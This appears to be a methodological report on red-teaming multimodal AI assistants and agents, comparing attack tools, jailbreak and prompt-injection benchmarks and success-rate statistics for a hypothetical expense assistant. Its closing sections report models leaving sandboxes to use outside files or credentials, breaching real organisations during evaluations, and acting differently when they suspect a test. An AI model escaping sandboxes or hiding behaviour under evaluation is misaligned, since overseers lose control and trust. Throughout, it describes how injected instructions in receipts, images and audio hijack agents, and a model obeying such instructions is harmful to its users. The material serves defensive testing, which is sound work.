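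MUSE's evaluator is a model that sorts answers into five levels: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no relevant response. Each run gets the most compliant level that any of its turns reached. The hard attack success rate (ASR) counts only full compliance, and the soft ASR also counts partial compliance. The difference between the two shows how much a result depends on whether partial compliance counts as a success.

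| Tool | Source of the attacks | Turns | Evaluator | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Mostly fixed prompts | Mostly one | Detectors for each probe | Log of attempts and a summary |
| PyRIT | Fixed lists or an attacking model | One or several | Scorers the tester chooses or writes | Database of conversations |
| Promptfoo | A model that has a description of the application | One or several | Mostly a grading model | Test cases, answers and verdicts |
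| OpenRT | 37 published methods | One or several, some with cooperating attackers | Refusal phrases, or a model's score from 1 to 5 | Prompts, answers and times for each step |
| MUSE | An attacking model that follows one of three methods | One or several | A model that chooses among five levels | The whole run, including the files sent |

These tools are in active development, and their features change between releases. A test record should give the tool's version and name any attacking and grading models, because changing the attacking model can affect the results more than changing the tool.

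### What "multimodal" means on a feature list

The table has no column for modalities because published labels are unreliable. Wang and colleagues list PyRIT as text-only in their comparison of ten frameworks, while the revised MUSE paper describes PyRIT as supporting multimodal payloads. Both could be describing the same software, because Wang and colleagues count only attack methods from peer-reviewed papers and so might ignore a function that prints any text onto a picture. That explanation is a guess, but a tester can check the installed version in a few minutes by having the tool send a picture of a nonsense word, asking the model to read it back, and confirming that the request contained an image and not just a file name.

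A tool correctly labeled multimodal can be so in two ways, and the difference matters more than the label. It can deliver a written attack as text in an image or as synthetic speech. It can also create an attack that depends on the medium, such as altered pixels, a photograph that completes a harmless-sounding request, or a recording with an added echo. MUSE does only the first, which its developers list as a limitation. OpenRT does both. It includes *FigStep*'s printed lists and a gradient-based attack that alters pixels.

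Converting text prompts into images or speech helps check whether a model's safety rules carry over from typing, because the words stay the same, but it misses attacks that have no written form. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) used a speech synthesiser to read out questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. GPT-4o's audio model gave unacceptable answers to 25 per cent of the plain recordings and to 74 per cent of those with an added echo. A tool that only turned text into speech would have missed two thirds of the successful attacks.

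Converted text is also cleaner than most real input, since a tool prints crisp letters on a plain background, while employees photograph creased receipts in restaurants. If the assistant follows an instruction in the clean image, the tester still has to find out whether the instruction works in an ordinary photograph. If the assistant doesn't follow it in the clean image, a worse photograph is unlikely to help the attacker, though it might get past a filter that relies on text recognition.

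Attacks native to a medium have the opposite weakness. An altered picture can fail to transfer to the target model or to survive resizing, even when a plainly printed sentence would have worked. It also has no typed equivalent, so testers can't use it to tell whether pictures are riskier than text. A test plan therefore needs both kinds of attack, but a team with time for only one should start with converted text, which takes less effort and gives results that are easier to interpret.

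### Whether pictures and speech help the attacker

Wang and colleagues report a "modality gap", in which pictures often get past safety training that works on text. Kumar and colleagues report that attacks using altered pictures or recordings succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time on models where text attacks had a success rate of 0 per cent. In MUSE's revised results, the choice of medium makes little consistent difference. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that changes to the text accounted for most of the success of its attack on GPT-5.

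The studies used different attacks, baselines, models and evaluators. Each of these can change a success rate more than the medium does, which explains much of the conflict between their results.

#### The attack method

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models on harmful requests from the public HarmBench set. They report results for 35 attacks, all except the two that need model weights. The average ASR was 49.14 per cent, ranging from 13.4 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Those two scores are not strictly comparable, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the ten models that faced both text and picture attacks, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the ten that faced only the 26 text attacks.

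Across the ten models that faced both kinds of attack, text attacks in their results table average 44.9 per cent and picture attacks 39.0 per cent, so the figures don't support a general advantage for pictures. Picture attacks did better on only two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (19.2 per cent against 11.4 per cent for text) and Llama 4 Maverick (by less than a percentage point).

The differences within each medium are much larger. Across the same ten models, *FigStep* averaged 13 per cent, while IDEATOR, a picture attack that uses a model to devise both the picture and the text, averaged 77 per cent. Among the text attacks, RedQueen averaged 4 per cent and EvoSynth, which uses several models to evolve programs that write attacks, averaged 97 per cent. Testers who compared only IDEATOR with RedQueen would conclude that picture attacks are far more dangerous than text attacks, but they would conclude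 the opposite if they compared *FigStep* with EvoSynth.

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show why image attacks are still worth testing. Ten of the 26 text attacks never worked on it, but MML, an attack that has the model decode a disguised request in an image, succeeded 75 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the best text attack. On GPT-5.2, MML succeeded only 4.5 per cent of the time. A model can therefore be seriously vulnerable to a particular image attack even though text attacks succeed more often on average across models and attacks.

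#### The baseline

MUSE's developers made a simpler comparison, which isolates the medium better. They took 200 harmful requests and sent each one once, without any disguise, in every medium that each of six models accepts. Typed requests had a hard ASR of 3.1 per cent and a soft ASR of 4.4 per cent. These are the rates at which each model refused, directly or indirectly:

| Model | Text | Picture | Sound | Video |
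|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94–98% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 96% | 99% | 92–94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 96% | 95% | 92–93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 94% | 93% | 90–91% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | not accepted | not accepted |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 96% | not accepted | not accepted |

The two figures for video come from two ways of combining the sound with the picture. In almost every case, moving a plain request out of text changed the refusal rate by only a few percentage points, and sometimes the model refused more often. GPT-4o looks like an exception, but none of its valid answers to pictures counted as full compliance. The refusal rate leaves out answers that didn't respond to the request at all, so you can't subtract it from 100 per cent to get the success rate or conclude that GPT-4o answered 29 per cent of the pictured requests.

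The developers then ran the multi-turn attacks, for about 11,700 runs in total. With typed messages, PAIR reached full compliance in 74.8 per cent of runs and Crescendo in 28.5 per cent. Persistence clearly helped the attacker. When the medium changed from one turn to the next, Crescendo's rate fell to 24.0 per cent and Violent Durian's fell from 27.5 to 24.1 per cent. The developers conclude that switching media doesn't reliably make attacks more likely to succeed or make them succeed sooner.

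The abstract of the first version of *MUSE*, by contrast, reported that switching made attacks succeed sooner by destabilising the models' defences in the early turns. One result in the revised paper still seems to support this. Under Crescendo, the average first success came earlier on all six models when switching was used, moving from turn 5.8 to turn 4.5 on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That average is misleading because it covers only the runs that succeeded. Suppose ten runs succeed without switching, five at turn 4 and five at turn 8, so the average is turn 6. If switching makes the five later runs fail, the average drops to turn 4. The attack then looks faster, although no run succeeded earlier and only half as many succeeded. To compare speed fairly, the tester has to include the failed runs, for example by comparing the share of all runs that had succeeded by turn 4.

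Promptfoo's vulnerability database still repeats the older claim. Its entry *Inter-Turn Modality Jailbreak* states that switching speeds up attacks and reaches a hard ASR of up to 90 to 100 per cent. The first abstract, however, credited that figure to multi-turn attacks in general and noted that switching did not uniformly raise the final rate. The entry does mention that nobody has documented an independent reproduction. A company that planned its tests from this entry might put a lot of effort into alternating pictures and recordings when a more persistent typed attack would find more weaknesses.

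Zhao and colleagues also used a baseline built from 30 known jailbreak techniques, sorted by whether they change the structure, the meaning or the symbols of a text or a picture. A language model chooses a compatible technique of each of these six kinds, and other models then write the text and draw the picture. The attack can try up to ten times per request and stops when it succeeds. Its average ASR on five models was 95.48 per cent, over 350 requests. This rate counts any success within ten tries, so it shouldn't be compared with a rate for single attempts.

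To find out what each medium contributed, they ran parts of the attack on GPT-5 with 50 requests about illegal activities:

| Techniques used | Success rate | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | not reported |
| Picture only | 24% | 8.7 |
| Text only | 94% | 2.4 |
| Both | 100% | 1.9 |

Adding pictures to the text techniques gained six percentage points, or three requests out of 50. The picture-only test was a poor measure of pictures because the typed part still contained the original harmful request, which Zhao and colleagues think GPT-5's outer filter caught. *FigStep*, by contrast, keeps the typed request harmless. The experiment shows that rewriting the text was enough to defeat GPT-5 in most cases, but not how well a picture works when the text beside it is harmless.

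#### The models and the topics

In the full results from Zhao and colleagues, the effect of *FigStep* on its own depended on the model. On a LLaVA-1.6 model, direct requests succeeded 33 per cent of the time and *FigStep* 83 per cent. On VLGuard, a LLaVA model with added safety training, the rate fell from 30 per cent for direct requests to 8 per cent for *FigStep*. On GPT-5, it was 8 per cent for direct requests and 6 per cent for *FigStep*. A test of only one of these models could therefore suggest that pictures help attacks, hinder them or make little difference, depending on the model chosen.

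Success rates also depend on the subject of the requests. Kumar and colleagues report that *FigStep* succeeded against Llama 4 models 9.1 per cent of the time on general harmful requests and 75 per cent on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Wang and colleagues tested the same attack using HarmBench and found success rates of 42.5 per cent on Llama 4 Maverick and 25.5 per cent on Llama 4 Scout.

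The largest contrasts come from Kumar and colleagues, who used 1,900 prompts to test seven models, four with pictures and three with sound. Besides *FigStep*, they tried splitting the harmful words across several pictures, and masking one word in a typed request so that the model had to read it from a picture. Splitting the words succeeded 89 per cent of the time on a Llama 4 model with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. Adding an echo to recordings raised the success rate on the same topics to about 75 per cent on two of the three audio models. On general harmful requests, most changes to the sound succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time.

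There are reasons to treat these contrasts as upper estimates. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, and they left out kinds of samples that had little effect on the models they tested. They report that GPT-4o had a rate of 0 per cent on text and 74 per cent on sound for identical content. However, the text and picture tests used a GPT-4o release from August 2024, while the sound tests used a separate audio preview from October, so part of the gap could be a difference between two models.

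Some of their general statements also go further than the results. They write that the split-picture attack exceeded 70 per cent on these dangerous topics across all models, but GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o peaked at between 17 and 24 per cent. They also contrast Gemini's resistance to pictures with its weakness to sound, although they list Gemini only in the sound tests. The echo result is still worth following up, because adding an echo is easy and the rise was large. A company that accepts voice notes can repeat the test on its own model in an afternoon.

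#### The attacking model and the evaluator

Much of an automated attack's success depends on the model that writes it. When MUSE's developers replaced GPT-4o with a DeepSeek model as the attacker on 50 of the requests, average hard ASR against the same target models rose from 25 to 69 per cent for Crescendo, from 25 to 40 per cent for Violent Durian, and from 69 to 83 per cent for PAIR. By comparison, switching the medium between turns changed Crescendo's rate by less than five percentage points.

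The evaluator can have a similar effect. Crescendo's hard ASR was 28.5 per cent, but its soft ASR was 72.6 per cent because it included the 44.1 per cent of runs that ended in partial compliance. The attack would look very effective in a study that counts partial answers and mediocre in a stricter one. MUSE also compared two judging models on the same 190 responses, of which GPT-4o labelled 12.1 per cent as full compliance and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7 per cent. MUSE used GPT-5.2 as its judge, partly because GPT-4o was already the attacker and one of the targets.

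Even the stricter judge applied the full-compliance label more loosely than people did. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with only 58 per cent of those labels. The reviewers often disagreed with each other about where full compliance begins, so the mismatch is partly due to the difficulty of the question and not just to a faulty judge.

The other studies defined success differently. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the answers and counted only the top score of 5 as a success. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 give a yes or no. For Llama 4 Scout, 155 of their 305 successes were instructions that came with a warning, and another evaluator might reasonably rate some of those as partial. Success rates from these studies can't be compared unless someone judges the answers again by the same standard.

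Recent models seem to refuse a plain harmful request about as often in a picture or a recording as in text. The most convincing evidence for this comes from MUSE's single requests, because they hold the wording, the models and the evaluator fixed. This is an improvement on the open models of 2023, which *FigStep* defeated easily. There is much weaker evidence that models resist attacks that exploit the medium, and both the echo and MML's disguised pictures suggest that some don't.

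### Choosing a tool for the expense assistant

All four studies measure jailbreaks, while the expense company is mostly worried about prompt injection. A model that refuses to describe a weapon in any medium may still approve a claim because of an instruction on the receipt. The company therefore can't use the published rates to decide which model to buy or to identify its weakest route. It should choose a tool based on whether it can run the tests in the company's own threat table.

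First, the tool must be able to use the real routes. For the highest-ranked threat, it has to e-mail an attachment to the assistant's address, wait for the claim to go through, and match the result to the right message. A tool that can only call the model directly can't test this route. PyRIT suits this best of the five because the tester can program the target, but somebody on the team must be able to write Python. Promptfoo is a reasonable alternative for a team that prefers configuration files and is willing to write a small connecting script.

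The tool also has to let the company set its own success condition for an attack. If the assistant replies "Claim 17 approved", an evaluator that looks for dangerous content could easily record a failed attack, because nothing in the reply is harmful. OpenRT's scoring scale and MUSE's five levels both measure how far a model complied with a harmful request, so neither fits without changes. The evaluator should instead check the success condition in the threat table, such as an entry in the payment record.

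Testers can next compare the records each tool keeps. MUSE records whole runs, which is a good pattern to copy even in another tool. The tool should also be able to label and group the six versions of a goal so that the tester can match their results.

Testers can rule out some attacks as too expensive or unrealistic. Wang and colleagues found that, against GPT-5.2, the GPTFuzzer attack used 9.44 million tokens and 9,705 calls and succeeded on 11 per cent of requests. FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of the text, used fewer than 200,000 tokens and succeeded on 13.5 per cent. Testers should therefore start with attacks that use fewer tokens. If the mailbox accepts 20 claims a day from unknown senders, a stranger would need about 16 months to make 9,705 attempts. An attacker could still practise on a similar model elsewhere and send only the best result, so testers should try a few strong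 attacks prepared this way.

The other tools still have uses. The company could run garak against the chat box after each update as an inexpensive check that old attacks haven't started working again. OpenRT could help it compare two candidate models before buying one, as long as it uses the same attacks and evaluator for both and treats the result as evidence about jailbreaks only. MUSE would suit closer testing of long conversations, such as one in which an employee gradually persuades the assistant to reveal how it selects claims for review. The team should use invented receipts with every tool, because an outside attacking model would otherwise receive employees' data.

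Before choosing a tool, the tester can try it on three claims whose correct results are known. The first is an ordinary receipt, and the tool should record no successful attack. The second has a nonsense word printed on it, which should appear when the assistant repeats what it read. For the third, the tester sets the test payment system to approve a claim that should go to finance under the policy, and the tool should record a successful attack. If the tool gets any of these wrong, its score on 6,000 submissions can't be trusted, and the tester should fix the connection or the evaluator before sending any attacks.

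## Testing agents that act on images, documents and sound

A tester has to check what an agent changed as well as what it wrote. Suppose the chosen tool e-mails the expense assistant a receipt with a hostile instruction printed on it, and the assistant replies, "I have sent this claim to finance." The assistant may have called the payment tool and sent the money before it wrote that reply, even though the reply suggests that the attack failed.

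### How a test environment checks the result

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used environment for this kind of test. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. The state of each simulation is everything stored in it, such as e-mails, calendar entries and payments. The agent receives a user task, such as paying a bill, and tools that read and change the state. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could have put it, such as in the body of an e-mail. When the agent stops, one function checks whether it completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was met.

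Both functions are ordinary code. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the evaluator because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over a model that reads the agent's output.

For the expense assistant, the parts could be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| User task | "Process this morning's claims and e-mail each employee the result" |
| Planted content | One receipt among ten has a printed instruction to approve it |
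| Tools | Copies of the payment, e-mail, policy and note tools, filled with invented data |
| Attack check | The payment system shows an approval for a claim that the policy sends to finance |
| Task check | The nine honest claims have the right amounts, and each employee has one correct e-mail |

The attack check in the table would miss an assistant that left the claim alone but sent a colleague's bank details to the supplier. The tester can catch more by comparing the whole state before and after the run, removing the changes that the user task requires, and reading what remains. The comparison should include outgoing network requests, because a leak through an image link changes nothing in the company's records. The assistant also saves notes, so an instruction planted in one run may take effect only when it handles a later claim. The tester should therefore process at least one more clean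 claim before closing the run.

AgentDojo reports three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Suppose the assistant handles 90 of 100 batches correctly without an attack. Under attack, it handles 70 correctly, makes an improper payment in 8, and leaves honest claims unfinished in the other 22 without making an improper payment. The ASR is 8 per cent, but the assistant also handles 20 fewer batches correctly than it did without the attack.

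Another control checks whether the agent is able to carry out the attacker's task at all. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also gives the agent each malicious task as an ordinary user request. If the expense assistant can't change a supplier's account number even when an authorised manager asks, its failure to do so for an attacker doesn't show that it resisted the attack.

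### What AgentDojo found

AgentDojo's first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. It paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same simulation, giving 629 attacked cases in which each user task appears five to nine times. The best models of 2024 completed fewer than 66 per cent of the user tasks when there was no attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25 per cent of cases, and adding a separate injection detector cut this to 8 per cent. Most models lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack.

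More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection worked. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect limited capability, so a company that upgrades to a more capable model should repeat its attack tests even if the old model passed them all.

These scores are now old, and the attacks were generic messages that the researchers had not adapted to each model. The benchmark itself is still in use. *StepGuard* (2026), which studies models that check an agent's steps, uses AgentDojo along with a newer text benchmark called AgentDyn. AgentDyn has longer tasks in shopping, on GitHub and in daily life, and some of its outside content contains helpful instructions, as real documents often do. An invoice, for example, has to tell the reader which account to pay. An agent that ignored every instruction in a document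 would do very well in an attack test but would fail at tasks such as paying that invoice.

### Attacks through screens and documents

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that reach an agent through what it sees on a screen. Its 306 cases place malicious instructions in pop-ups, messages and e-mails on copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a Messenger chat and an e-mail client. A person would notice most of these instructions, but the test scenario is that the user has left the agent to work alone. Some agents could use only a browser, while others could also open files and run commands on the computer.

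The researchers counted attempted and completed attacks separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, controlling a whole computer, attempted the malicious task in 47.8 per cent of the Amazon cases and completed it in 31.7 per cent. GPT-5, working in a browser, attempted the task in all of its Amazon cases and completed it in 96.5 per cent. In the e-mail cases, GPT-5 attempted the task in 56.7 per cent and completed it in 50 per cent.

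Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's built-in defences for the lower attack completion rates of the agents with full computer access. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in both that set-up and the browser set-up. Its results on Amazon fit this explanation, as it completed 100 per cent of the attacks in the browser and 31.7 per cent with full computer access. In Messenger the order reversed, with 16.7 per cent in the browser and 46.2 per cent with full computer access, and in e-mail the rates were almost equal. The two set-ups also used different test cases, so the comparison can't show how much the defences helped.

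Their most useful result for the expense company is that Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7 per cent of e-mail cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but in only 16.7 per cent when the user had asked for a summary. An instruction to send something seems to fit with the job of replying. The expense assistant's job is to approve payments and send e-mails, which is what an attacker would ask for, so testing it only on summarising receipts will probably understate the risk. Eric's poster experiment, in which all the attacks failed, used a summary task.

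The position of the attack also mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable when the hostile message came late in the task, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable when it came early. The tester should therefore put the hostile receipt first in some batches and last in others.

*VPI-Bench* uses three language models instead of AgentDojo's coded checks. The models read a record of the agent's actions and vote on whether it completed the attack. Their verdicts on completion matched human labels 95 per cent of the time, which is good, but a coded check of the payment record would avoid the remaining errors.

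*MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) covers more media, with 1,083 cases across websites, desktop computers, phones, documents and video. In the document cases, which include receipts, the injected instruction changed the output as the attacker intended 51.5 per cent of the time for GPT-5, 58 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 21 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. These models were about a year old when the benchmark appeared.

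For websites, desktops and phones, this test counts an attack as successful if the model gives coordinates that fall on the hostile button, but no software clicks it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and they also measured the opposite problem, in which the model follows the attacker's aim but its coordinates miss the button. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on desktop screens, the attack success rate was 42.6 per cent, and it rose to 79 per cent when they also counted cases in which the model adopted the attacker's aim, abandoned the user's task or produced unusable output. Counting only coordinates that hit the button can therefore miss attacks that redirected the model, although some of the added cases may be plain confusion.

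Some of the prompts in *MMA-SafetyBench* instructed agents to deal with pop-up messages on their own, which could have made the attacks easier. With more neutral prompts that also instructed the models to treat what they saw as evidence, the average attack success rate fell from 55.2 to 50.6 per cent, so the prompts explain little of the result. However, the 209 desktop cases reuse 42 user tasks, so they provide less evidence than 209 separate tasks would.

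The clearest evidence for checking the state comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, who followed an attack through each stage. They computed a picture with no readable instruction and put it on web pages that an agent visited during a harmless task. The aim was to make the agent type a command that would copy a private file, change a setting or stop a service. They combined 15 attacker goals with two web pages, four harmless tasks and five agents, for 600 cases:

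| Stage | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model wrote the attacker's command, in tests outside the live system | 84.5% |
| The agent's software recognised the command as an action | 47.0% |
| The file, setting or service changed as the attacker wanted | 20.3% |

A test that checked only the model's text would have given a figure four times as high as the real rate of damage. Part of the first drop may come from moving the image from the training set-up to live pages. In some successful cases, the agent ran the malicious command and then finished the user's task, so a user who looked only at the finished work would have seen nothing wrong.

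Liu and colleagues ran their tests under conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker had the weights of each model, all of them small and open, and every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands. The 20.3 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a large closed model. The stage-by-stage count is still a good format for the expense assistant's own test records.

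*FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, applies coded checks to long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. These tasks are closer to office work than those in most of the research, but PromptArmor's claim of the highest success rates against leading models needs independent confirmation.

None of these benchmarks includes attacks through sound. To test voice notes, the tester can reuse the user task, tools and checks from the receipt test and replace the hostile receipt with a recording that has a second voice in the background. The test record has to include the transcript, as in any test of voice notes.

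### Success rates after one attempt and after many

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Results for the same model can therefore vary widely with the environment and the number of attempts allowed.

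The number of attempts is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose a report gives an ASR of 2 per cent for single attempts. If the attack has the same 2 per cent chance in every scenario and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. But the ASR would also be 2 per cent if the attack always worked in 2 per cent of the scenarios and never in the rest, and then the share of scenarios broken after 100 attempts would still be 2 per cent.

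Both are special cases of one formula. If the attack has a chance pᵢ of working on each try in scenario i, and there are m scenarios, the expected share broken after n attempts is

S(n) = (1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Three sets of scenarios with the same single-attempt rate give very different results:

| Chance of success per attempt | After 1 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in every scenario | 2% | 18% | 87% |
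| 20% in a tenth of the scenarios, zero in the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| 100% in one scenario in 50, zero in the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The company would respond differently to each. If every scenario is slightly weak, a limit of 20 attempts lowers the attacker's chance of success from 87 to 33 per cent. If one scenario always fails, a limit doesn't help, because an attacker who finds it needs only one attempt and can use it again. The company has to find and fix that scenario.

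Published results fall in between. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan broke through Claude Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have been about 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100. The measured rate after ten attempts is close to that, but more than a third of the cases withstood all 100. Evidently, either some cases are much harder than others or the later attempts were too similar to the ones that had already failed.

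Developers often use a method called Best-of-N, in which the attacker sends many variations of a prompt and needs only one to work. Hughes and colleagues introduced it for jailbreaks in 2024, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They applied this simple method to three modalities by randomly changing the capitalisation of text, the fonts and colours of words in images, and the speed and pitch of speech. Their results for particular models are now mostly of historical interest, but the paper made the number of attempts a standard consideration in testing.

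Anthropic later gave an adaptive Best-of-N attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser test environments. Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8 per cent without safeguards, 7.6 per cent with the old safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. The improved safeguards clearly helped, but the rate is the share of attacks the model encountered that succeeded, not the share of environments the attacker eventually broke. Each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4 per cent is between about 31 and 45 successes. If the attacker used all 100 attempts in every environment, there were about 22 to 32 environments, and the successes could have come from just one of them or from all of them.

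The figures for newer models are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that Opus 5 improved most in resistance to injection in its agent tests.

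This is real progress, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. If the true attack success rate in browser scenarios were 2 per cent, a sample of 129 would still contain no successful attacks about 7 per cent of the time. A 2 per cent success rate after 15 attempts is also consistent with anywhere from 2 to about 13 per cent after 100, even if the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts.

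Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) shows the model matching or beating Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic replaced its most capable models in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the new system card, lists prompt injection in agents in its contents, so a company choosing a model should read the new card before relying on any of the figures above.

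A report should give the number of scenarios, the number of attempts in each, and the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, so that readers can tell the rows of the table apart. It should also list the successes for each scenario, because an average doesn't show whether they cluster. It should state whether the attacker sent the same file again or changed it, whether the attacker saw the replies, whether the tester reset the system between attempts, and which safeguards were on. The expense assistant accepts 20 claims a day from unknown senders, so a stranger could make 100 attempts in five days, and its finance team should ask for the 100-attempt figure.

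### PyRIT, human attackers and a vendor's claim

PyRIT looked like the best fit for the expense company because a tester can program its targets and scorers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) reports that, without extensions, PyRIT judges what a model writes about using a tool but does not observe whether the agent used it. The assessment lists tests of tool misuse as partly supported, and tracking an agent's state and testing several cooperating agents as unsupported. It rates PyRIT's coverage at 80 per cent for prompts aimed at agents and 40 per cent for checks of the system around the model. These ratings don't measure how many attacks PyRIT would find.

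Testers can easily overlook this weakness because PyRIT can run a test called "role escalation", whose roles and permissions exist only in the conversation. If the model refuses to act as a finance manager, the tester learns something about the model but not whether the payment system would have accepted the request. For the ASR to measure more than the assistant's replies, the expense company has to write its own e-mail target, payment-record scorer and code that resets the environment between runs.

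People still find attacks that automated tools miss, and some companies now pay for these attacks in public competitions. The Fortune article *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest with $300,000 in prizes for injections hidden in content that an agent will read. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. Public contestants attack models with safeguards on, while vetted participants in private contests sometimes attack models without them.

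Contest results are good evidence that a particular attack works but weaker evidence of how often attacks work, because contestants choose targets and methods they expect to work. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that setting up attacks on agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people can do it. If break-ins become rarer, this smaller pool of capable attackers may be part of the reason, along with stronger models. The expense company could reuse successful contest attacks where the organisers publish them, or pay a few experienced people to attack its test copy for a week.

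Vendors' announcements warrant more caution. In July 2026 DeepKeep, which sells AI security products, announced what it called a new class of visual prompt injection, "InkJect". The attacker hides instructions in an image in a public code repository. In DeepKeep's example, a developer asked a model to add an information page to a website, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker. DeepKeep named two OpenAI and two Anthropic models as susceptible and notified both companies, but its announcement gives no success rates.

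InkJect's mechanism is plausible, since other researchers had already shown that models follow instructions printed in images. DeepKeep's claim of novelty is doubtful for the same reason. It counts little more than one academic paper on the subject, although *FigStep*, the oncology study by Clusmann and colleagues and *VPI-Bench* all appeared earlier. Its more interesting claim is that text-recognition filters missed slanted or distorted text that the models could still read. A tester can check this on the expense assistant by photographing the same receipt at several angles and comparing the text the filter extracts with the text the assistant copies out. InkJect is a good reason to run that test, but its risk remains unmeasured until an independent group publishes rates with clean images and typed versions for comparison.

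### Keeping the test away from real systems

An agent that follows a hostile instruction during a test will use whatever accounts and connections it can reach. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) cites recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as one reason for greater uncertainty about the risk of catastrophic harm.

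Anthropic has also measured how readily its models leave a test area. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most could not be solved without escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. This is an improvement, but testers can't rely on a model's restraint, especially in a test designed to overcome it.

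Google's Chrome team describes a stronger setup in *Mirror Dimension for Agents*. The agent's browser runs in a sandbox, and a local program intercepts every request it makes. If the agent opens YouTube, it sees the usual address, but the page comes from one of thousands of invented websites on Google's machines. Every run starts from an identical clean copy, so an action in one run can't affect the next.

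The familiar addresses also make the measurement more reliable. Google found that sending the agent to an obvious test address made the model suspect an evaluation, and a model that suspects one may behave differently. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, so the problem may be growing. For the expense assistant, the label "test claim 17" should stay in the tester's records, and the assistant should see an ordinary claim number, a believable supplier and a normal amount.

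The expense company needs only a copy of the assistant on a separate network, with a payment system that moves no money, a mail server that delivers only to test mailboxes, and passwords that work nowhere else. The network should block all other outgoing connections and record each attempt, since an attempt to reach a stranger's server is evidence of an attack that got past the model. If the assistant depends on a model hosted by another company, the tester has to allow that one connection and send only invented receipts through it. After each independent run, the tester restores the claims, mailboxes and saved notes. In tests of planted notes, the tester waits until the later claim is finished before restoring them.

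Before submitting the first hostile receipt, the tester should try by hand to reach outside the test environment by sending an e-mail to an outside address, opening a public website, and logging in to the real payment system with the test password. All three attempts should fail. Somebody also has to watch the runs and be able to stop them, because a test that processes several hundred claims an hour overnight can do a lot of damage before anyone reads the log.

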